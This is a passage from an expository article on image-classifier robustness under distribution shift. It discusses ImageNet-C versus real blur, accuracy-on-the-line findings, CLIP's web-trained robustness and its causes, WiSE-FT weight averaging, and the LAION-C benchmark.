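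A second collection, Real Blurry Images, tests whether ImageNet-C's simulated blur is a fair substitute for real blur. The team searched Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates, with the rate for simulated blur averaged over ImageNet-C's four blur types.

| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
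|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| First trained on about 21,000 ImageNet classes | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% |

Every method that reduced error on simulated blur also reduced it on real blur, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both. DeepAugment and AugMix hardly change error on clean images, so a generally better network does not explain the improvement.

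However, DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only seven on real blur, so ImageNet-C overstated the benefit nearly threefold. The differences between AugMix, DeepAugment and the larger training set are also too small to mean much with only 1,000 photographs. Some of the 58.7% error must come from other difficulties in the blurry photographs, which training against blur could not be expected to fix. That share cannot be measured without sharp versions of the same photographs.

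The augmentation methods helped much less on the other two collections. For one of these, the team trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of business from shopfronts in Google Street View, using pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. Testing on pictures from earlier years or an older camera changed the error little. On French shopfronts, ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix brought it down to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

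The last collection shows clothing at different sizes, viewpoints and levels of zoom, with some items partly hidden. ResNet-50's average precision was 77.6 on pictures like its training images and 55.1 on the others. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, so the gap hardly changed. The collection varies some of the same things as ObjectNet, and scores on the shifted pictures again mostly followed scores on the unshifted ones.

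### What the two teams disagreed about

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their results as contradicting Taori and colleagues, and wrote that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". They were responding to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper, in which the natural shifts were ImageNetV2 and video frames. In the later version, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their tests. They found an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, but none for DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

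The measurements are therefore consistent with each other. Augmentation helped with renditions and blur but not with ordinary new photographs, shopfronts in another country or objects in unusual poses. The choice of measure doesn't explain the dispute either, because the gain on ImageNet-R is large with or without adjustment for ImageNet accuracy.

Researchers disagree about what to assume when nobody has tested a natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues take success on ImageNet-C as a reason to expect some benefit. Taori and colleagues argue that an average over many corruptions is not a general measure of robustness, and that each natural shift needs its own test. The evidence favours Taori and colleagues, though much of it comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They conclude that the methods they tested help with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with geographic changes,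 and that none helped consistently.

ImageNet-C can still be a useful guide within that range. Across all non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and robustness to the renditions in ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among models that used a robustness method other than adversarial training. A developer choosing between augmentation methods for a classifier of drawings could therefore learn something from the mCE. The near-zero correlation with ObjectNet gives no reason to consult the mCE for household objects in odd poses.

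### Accuracy on the line

Both teams' results raise the question of why ordinary models' accuracies fall along a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained about 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) to find out how widespread the pattern is. They included deep networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by the most similar training pictures.

The team plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Like log odds, the scale stretches the top end, so going from 98% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. The table shows how well a straight line fits on this scale, where an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

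| Training images | Test images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures taken from ImageNet) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| Camera traps, after training on ImageNet | Other camera traps | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
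| Tissue samples from three hospitals | Tissue samples from another hospital | 0.40 |

Where the fit was good, changing a model's settings, training time or number of training images moved the model along the same line.

Miller and colleagues use a simple artificial case to show how such a line can arise. There are two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each "image" $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, scattered around the class centre $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is its list of weights. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, so on the probit scale the accuracy is the fraction inside the brackets.

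The shift then multiplies the class centre by $\alpha$ and the scatter by $\gamma$, and also moves the centre a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the curve above.) Putting the new centre and scatter into the same fraction gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal D'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal D})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

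The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term moves individual models off that line, but when $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy falls to about 76% and one with 97.7% falls to about 92%, whatever their weights.

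Real photographs don't follow a bell curve, so the formula proves nothing about ImageNet, but it is useful for identifying when the line should break. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose a $\Delta$ that is not perpendicular to it. Extra training data from other sources can contain information about $\Delta$, which may lift a model above the line. Scatter that grows more in some directions than in others also breaks the line.

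Miller and colleagues tested the last condition on CIFAR-10. Ordinary Gaussian noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. When they used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This fits Yin and colleagues' frequency account, since two networks with equal clean accuracy may differ in how much they rely on fine detail. The fits were better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, and nobody has explained why.

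When the baseline is a straight line in log odds, a model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Replacing half of PNASNet-5L's answers with random guesses would lower its accuracy to about 41.5% on ImageNet and 36% on ImageNetV2. A log-odds line through the scores of AlexNet and the intact PNASNet-5L predicts about 31% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 41.5% on ImageNet. The altered model would therefore have about five points of effective robustness, but its relative robustness would be −36 points, which is a good reason to report both measures.

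### Shifts where better models do worse

The tissue samples in the last row of the table come from the Camelyon17 dataset. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between 50%, the rate for guessing, and 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model left the $R^2$ at 0.39, so differences between random seeds do not account for the spread between models.

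The relationship can even be negative. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets, including Camelyon17, on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse after the shift. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared models trained in similar, standard ways, and such models tend to learn the same cues. In the boats and cars example, a study that included only classifiers using water would never have found the better rule.

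*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) describes another cause, wrong labels in the training data. A model that fits its training images perfectly also fits the wrong labels, and it can do so by using details unrelated to the class. Relying on these details may barely reduce accuracy on held-out images but reduce it sharply after a shift that changes them. Collecting more data of the same quality did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

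A tight line for a whole test set can also hide particular kinds of picture on which better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which models with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy. In some sets, these groups contained more than half of the images. Because the search was aimed at finding such groups, it does not show how often a user would meet these images together.

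### Why models can follow a line and still differ when tied

The strong trend on ImageNetV2 may seem to contradict the evidence that networks with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently after a shift. Much of the conflict disappears once one looks at the range of models in each comparison. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that held-out accuracy explains. Suppose a large group of models, from AlexNet to the best of their time, has a standard deviation of 8 points on the shifted images, and models typically miss the line by 0.5 points. Then

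$$R^2=1-\frac{0.5^2}{8^2}\approx0.996,$$

the same as the published figure for ImageNetV2. Now take only models whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The line predicts almost the same shifted accuracy for all of them, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 points, but they still miss it by 0.5. The $R^2$ within this group is $0.11^2/(0.11^2+0.5^2)$, or about 0.05. The line is as accurate as before, and it is useless for choosing among the tied models.

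That matters more on some shifts than on others. The four models in the table above with ImageNet accuracies between 75.8% and 76.7% differ by less than three points in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but they range from 41.6% to 58.3% on corruptions. In the seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, 50 ResNet-50s that tied on held-out images also differed widely on a synthetic shift, heavy pixelation. On a shift between hospitals, the gap among tied models can be 45 points.

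The two findings also concern different sets of models. Most of the published lines describe models trained in the standard way on one collection, while underspecification concerns every model the training data would allow, including ones that standard training seldom produces. A tight line may reflect similar training methods as much as any property of the photographs, as Teney and colleagues argue.

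A developer can check whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures by testing a range of existing models on a sample of them and plotting one accuracy against the other. If the points lie close to a rising line, held-out accuracy is a sensible guide for choosing between a weak model and a strong one. If they scatter, the developer has to test each candidate on the new pictures. The sample has to be large enough, because with 100 pictures chance can move a score by up to about ten points either way, which would scatter the points and hide a real trend.

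Training for the known shift can also reduce the scatter. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues varied the colours of the training pictures to imitate the differences between hospitals. Average accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably and the $R^2$ rose from 0.40 to 0.77, although individual models still varied a good deal. When they averaged the scores of ten training runs for each model, the $R^2$ reached 0.95.

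## Web-scale training: better robustness or wider exposure

Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets usually brought only small gains on natural shifts. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images. It scored two to three times as high on ObjectNet as an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Researchers still disagree about whether CLIP generalizes better to unfamiliar images or was simply trained on more kinds of image.

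### Classifying pictures from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder $g$ that turns an image into a list of numbers and a text encoder $h$ that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts both encoders so that the inner product $\langle g(x),h(s)\rangle$ is large when caption $s$ belongs to image $x$ and small when it belongs to another image.

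To use CLIP as a classifier, a tester writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon". CLIP's answer is the class whose caption fits best:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_j\,\langle g(x),h(s_j)\rangle.$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with $(0.8,\,0.6)$ for a picture, $(0.6,\,0.8)$ for the lemon caption and $(1,\,0)$ for the tennis ball caption. The picture's inner products with the two captions are 0.96 and 0.80, so CLIP labels the picture "lemon". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires none of ImageNet's labelled training images.

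The table compares the largest CLIP model with an ordinary ResNet-50. The CLIP scores are OpenAI's, as listed in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). The ResNet-50 score on ImageNetV2 is estimated from the trend among ImageNet models, and its ObjectNet range covers the results of D'Amour and colleagues and of Taesiri and colleagues.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
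|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63 to 64% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 36.1% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 26 to 36% | 70.0% |

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP claimed that the model closed the "robustness gap", the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted pictures, by up to 75%. OpenAI's explanation was that ImageNet models resemble a student who has revised only from past exam papers, while CLIP had not been trained for the ImageNet benchmark.

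OpenAI trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not rise. This shows that a model can improve a lot on ImageNet without improving elsewhere, but it does not explain why CLIP was already so good on the shifted sets.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with corresponding standard models and found that CLIP generally improved robustness only on natural shifts. ImageNetV2 was an exception among these shifts, where the CLIP models lost less accuracy than expected but were no more accurate than the standard models.

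### Separating the captions from the pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that researchers could not tell from its scores alone what made it more robust. OpenAI had already found that the network's design and size did not affect its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five remaining possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of image, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the task of matching images to captions.

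They ruled out the number of images based on earlier tests with smaller training sets, including Taori and colleagues'. To test the effect of the training captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The class name appeared in the text for 94% of them.

The team then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same images and image encoder design. Both fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

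These models were weak. The best of those trained on captions alone scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of language that appears only in stronger models. A second experiment partly addresses this objection, because it used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network with no language model on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of them whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions.

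The remaining two candidates also failed. Varying the test captions in over a hundred ways changed CLIP's accuracy a good deal, but it raised effective robustness no more than replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with matching tasks like CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training pictures explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied pictures without paying people to label them. Variety could explain the robustness in two very different ways. It might teach a network features that work on pictures of any kind, or it might just include more pictures like those in the test.

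### The choice of reference images

Researchers have to decide which images count as held out when they measure CLIP's effective robustness. CLIP's training images come from a different source than ImageNet's validation images, so its 76.2% accuracy on those validation images is already accuracy under distribution shift.

Suppose model A scores 80% on held-out pictures from its own training source and 60% on pictures from model B's source, and model B does the reverse. Both score 65% on a third collection. If A's source is the baseline, A drops from 80% to 65% while B rises from 60% to 65%, so B looks far more robust. If B's source is the baseline, A looks more robust by the same margin.

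*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this reversal in real models. It compares networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly had higher effective robustness when the reference was held-out YFCC pictures.

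Their remedy was to use both references at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on held-out pictures from the two sources, the predicted accuracy $\beta$ on the shifted pictures satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}=w_x\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+w_y\ln\frac{y}{1-y}+b,$$

where the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to many models. On the log-odds scale, this replaces the usual line with a plane.

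The next table covers 37 models trained on ImageNet and 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. It lists average effective robustness in points. Shi and colleagues fitted each baseline to both groups and to models trained on mixtures, so the ImageNet models can fall below it.

| Shifted images | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references |
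|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.6 | 8.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | −1.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The LAION models led by about 6 points on ObjectNet and 19 on ImageNet-R when ImageNet was the only reference, but these leads almost disappeared when both references were used. The plane also worked fairly well for models not used to fit it. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with one reference to 1.3 with two, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

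Shi and colleagues concluded that CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for both training sources. That conclusion depends on which effects of training the comparison is meant to remove. A model's score on LAION pictures largely reflects whether it trained on similar pictures. If such training makes a model better at drawings and cluttered kitchens, adjusting for the LAION score can remove that benefit from the measured robustness, even though users still get it. The plane accounts for CLIP's advantage without showing that web training does not help.

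The method also needs a held-out sample from each model's training source. Shi and colleagues could not apply it to OpenAI's original CLIP because OpenAI has not released the 400 million pictures it was trained on.

### Removing look-alike pictures

A more direct test is to remove the suspect images from the training set and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with the roughly 200 million LAION images left after removing near-duplicates, then added ImageNet's training images so that every model had at least those.

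There was reason to suspect that CLIP's robustness came from training on similar images. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in the full LAION collection, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the drawings that had a copy in the training data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

The team measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by comparing their lists of numbers from a CLIP image encoder. For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set $\mathcal{I}$. They then removed every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar still:

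$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\mathcal{I}}s(t,z).$$

After the reduction, the web collection was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. A small CLIP model was trained from scratch on each reduced collection.

| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
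| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Close to ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points when the closest drawings were removed from its training set. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP kept an advantage of roughly 30 points. Accuracy on ObjectNet changed by 0.3 points, less than it varied between training sets that had nothing to do with ObjectNet.

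Few LAION pictures met the criterion for removal in the ObjectNet experiment, because LAION was hardly closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was. The experiment therefore rules out copies and close look-alikes as the source of CLIP's ObjectNet score. It left nearly all of LAION's ordinary household photographs in place, so it doesn't test whether they contribute to the score.

### Removing a whole kind of picture

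The same objection applies to the drawings. Removing sketches that resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and horses, from which a model can still learn how drawings depict objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that drawings, paintings and other renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced collection from the 2023 study, compared with between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

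This time the team removed renditions altogether. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a network on most of them to sort the other LAION pictures. They set its threshold high enough that 98% of the pictures it accepted as natural were natural. This produced a set of 57 million natural pictures, mostly photographs, and a separate set of 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained pictures of the wrong kind.

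The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models, each trained on 57 million pictures. The photograph average includes ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and three other sets.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

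Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Sorting the pictures had also removed many ambiguous ones, but this is unlikely to have contributed to the fall, because replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions restored the lost accuracy (last row). The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models.

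Mayilvahanan and colleagues called CLIP's generalisation to new kinds of picture an illusion. The evidence for this is strong for drawings but points the other way for ObjectNet. Models trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full LAION dataset, averaged over ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified), so web photographs alone contain whatever helps CLIP with household objects.

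The matching experiment for ObjectNet would remove photographs of tipped-over chairs, dim bedrooms and crowded counters from the training data. None of these studies did this. It would be harder than removing drawings, which a network can learn to separate from photographs fairly reliably, because there is no clear boundary between an ordinary photograph of a chair and an unusual one.

### Why fine-tuning can lower shifted accuracy

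Companies that adopt a web-trained model usually fine-tune it on pictures from their own task. Wortsman and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning the largest CLIP model on ImageNet, updating either only the last layer or all layers. Their starting scores differ slightly from OpenAI's because they reran the model in different software.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
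|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 6 on ObjectNet and 9 on ImageNet-R. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the network to use any cue that predicts ImageNet's labels, including backgrounds and framing typical only of ImageNet. Training on ImageNet's pictures also does nothing to preserve the network's ability to recognise objects in paintings or cluttered rooms. Among the shifted test sets, fine-tuning helped only on ImageNetV2, whose pictures were chosen to resemble ImageNet's.

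The robustness lost in fine-tuning barely shows up in ImageNet accuracy. Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet and up to 8 points apart on the shifted sets. This is another example of underspecification, but here the runs differed in a training setting instead of the random seed. However, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that fine-tuned CLIP models, though less robust than zero-shot ones, were still significantly more robust than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

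The last row of the table comes from a method called WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It needs no further training. Wortsman and colleagues take each weight in the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, and the same weight in the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$, and compute

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the result is a plain average of the two models. It beat both of them on every test set in the table, and it runs as fast as either because it is a single network.

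It is surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch normally gives a network no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between their weights.

When the two models differ only in their last layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores for each class. Suppose the zero-shot model gives "lemon" 5 and "tennis ball" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined model picks "lemon", as the more confident zero-shot model did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet pictures, so the combined model tends to follow whichever model is better on that kind of picture.

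Wortsman and colleagues also report scores for the best possible $\alpha$, but they chose it by looking at the test results, so the scores at 0.5 are the fairer guide. Shi and colleagues tested WiSE-FT on smaller CLIP models trained on LAION. Measured against two references, its effective robustness averaged 4.7 points, but nearly all of this came from drawings and other renditions, and it was only 0.3 points on ObjectNet. They drew no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training source of an averaged network. The technique has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a model to keep its answers varied as well as accurate.

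### Comparing scores from newer models

Published robustness scores for recent web-trained models, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder and DINOv3 (all from 2025), do not always measure the same thing. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder can classify from captions without further training (zero-shot), as CLIP does. DINOv3 learns from images without captions, so a tester must first train a classifier on its output, usually with ImageNet's labels. For CLIP, that step alone raised ImageNet accuracy by about 9 points and lowered ObjectNet accuracy by 2 to 4. Comparing one model's zero-shot score with another's trained-classifier score therefore does not show which has the better image encoder.

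CLIP's ObjectNet score also depends on the wording of the class names. It is 2.3 points higher with the names that ObjectNet supplies than with ImageNet's names for the same objects. The wording does not affect an ordinary ImageNet network, which does not take class names as input. Some studies also keep only the classes that appear in all of their test sets, which changes the score too.

Model size and image resolution can make a much larger difference. OpenAI's small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 44.1% on ObjectNet. The largest, which divides each picture into finer patches and takes in pictures 336 pixels wide, scored 76.2% and 70.0%. Both were trained on the same 400 million pictures, so a higher ObjectNet score from a bigger model at a higher resolution does not show that its training data or method is better.

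Many researchers no longer run all of ImageNet-C. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, including image-text and self-supervised models, on nine types of corruption at severities 2 and 4. That suits their purpose of finding which images are likely to be misclassified, but an average over those 18 conditions is not comparable with an mCE over the full 75.

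### Reliability or coverage

People who accept all of these experiments can still disagree about how much CLIP's scores matter. On one view, broad exposure is a good way to make a classifier reliable. Someone who wants an app to recognise a kettle in a dim kitchen does not care whether the model has seen dim kitchens before, and people also learn to read drawings by looking at drawings. Web training also raised ObjectNet scores by tens of points, after years of work on augmentation had barely improved them.

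On the other view, ImageNet-R no longer measures what it was built to measure, which was whether a network that had seen few drawings could recognise them. For a model trained on millions of drawings, the same pictures are closer to an ordinary held-out test. Web collections also contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A high score then shows that the training data covered the kind of picture being tested, and gives little reason to expect success on kinds it did not cover.

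The two views predict different results on pictures that are rare on the web, and the evidence there fits the wider-exposure view better. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP correctly identified 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with 99.75% for people, and acknowledged that CLIP still generalised poorly to images outside its training data. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on satellite images and on camera-trap photographs of wildlife. Some of those low scores must be due to the difficulty of the tasks, since CLIP also has trouble telling apart closely related classes such as similar species. But handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, and simple networks trained on a few thousand of them do better than 88%.

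ObjectNet falls between these cases. Its photographs show common objects in ordinary homes, and removing close look-alikes or drawings from the training data did not lower CLIP's score. A strong result is therefore good evidence that a model will recognise household objects in phone pictures, which is what many users need. A developer whose pictures come from an X-ray machine or a factory line has no such evidence and would have to collect a test set from that source.

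## LAION-C: corruptions meant to be new to web-trained models

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Developers who train on billions of web pictures can hardly comply, because people often post blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows whether such a model can handle distortions it was not trained on. They offer six stranger distortions as a replacement.

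ImageNet-C scores have improved. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for the model of that name and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, where lower is better. Both are far ahead of an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.7 when its errors are divided by AlexNet's and about 61 when they aren't. The benchmark isn't quite saturated, since DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are still ten points apart on it, though their accuracies on clean ImageNet pictures differ by less than one point. The stronger complaint is that models may score well because they saw similar corruptions in training.

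### Six distortions and sixteen classes

Each distortion has five intensity levels, as in ImageNet-C.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | 28 pixels |
| Glitched | Slides random rectangles sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 rectangles, by 8% of the width | 20 rectangles, by 200% |
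| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent strokes | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric shapes | Scatters squares, circles and stars over the picture | 150 shapes | 1,000 |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other photographs, 16 pixels wide, at random | 100 pieces | 1,200 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid | By 50 brightness steps out of 255 | By 150 to 255 |

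(The description of Mosaic also calls its numbers the size of the grid, but a picture made of only 16 tiles could hardly be the easiest level.)

Geometric Shapes and Stickers test how well models recognize partly covered objects. Laugros and colleagues had found that a low mCE on ImageNet-C is no evidence of this ability. Even at level 1, the shapes hide about 62% of the object and the stickers about 66%.

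People cannot realistically choose among 1,000 classes, so Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, fruit and tool. They used 273 validation pictures for each broad class, excluding by hand any that showed objects from two classes. Applying six distortions at five levels each produced 131,040 images. The score is plain accuracy, and random guessing gives 6.25%.

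LAION-C uses distortions that early tests had shown to be hard for current models, with levels tuned so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing at level 5. This leaves room for later models to improve. It also makes low scores part of the design, which matters when those scores are used as evidence that the distortions are new.

### Whether the distortions are really new

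Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. First, they searched the 400-million-picture version of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The search doesn't show how common such pictures are, but Mintun and colleagues had found that a few similar training examples can be enough to improve a model's accuracy on a corruption.

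Li and colleagues do not report a similar search for their own distortions, and people post photo mosaics and glitch art online. A public tool for making such pictures inspired the Glitched program. Glitched and Mosaic may therefore be less new to a web-trained model than the luminance checkerboard is.

The second piece of evidence that the corruptions are new to the models is lower accuracy. The models' scores levelled off near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but were lower and more spread out on LAION-C. Using the same classes for both benchmarks was a sensible control, but a corruption can lower accuracy because it is hard, even if it is familiar. People have a lifetime's practice at recognising partly hidden objects, yet they averaged only 29.1% on the Stickers corruption.

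The larger spread of scores on LAION-C is also weak evidence that it separates models better. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C for nine models trained on LAION pictures, against about 10 on other benchmarks. But the overall LAION-C scores they published for four such models (36.4%, 42.3%, 54.8% and 57.3%) have a standard deviation of only 10 points. Most of the 27 probably comes from mixing easy and hard intensity levels. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66. This means they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order, so a developer choosing between two models would usually pick the same one with either benchmark.

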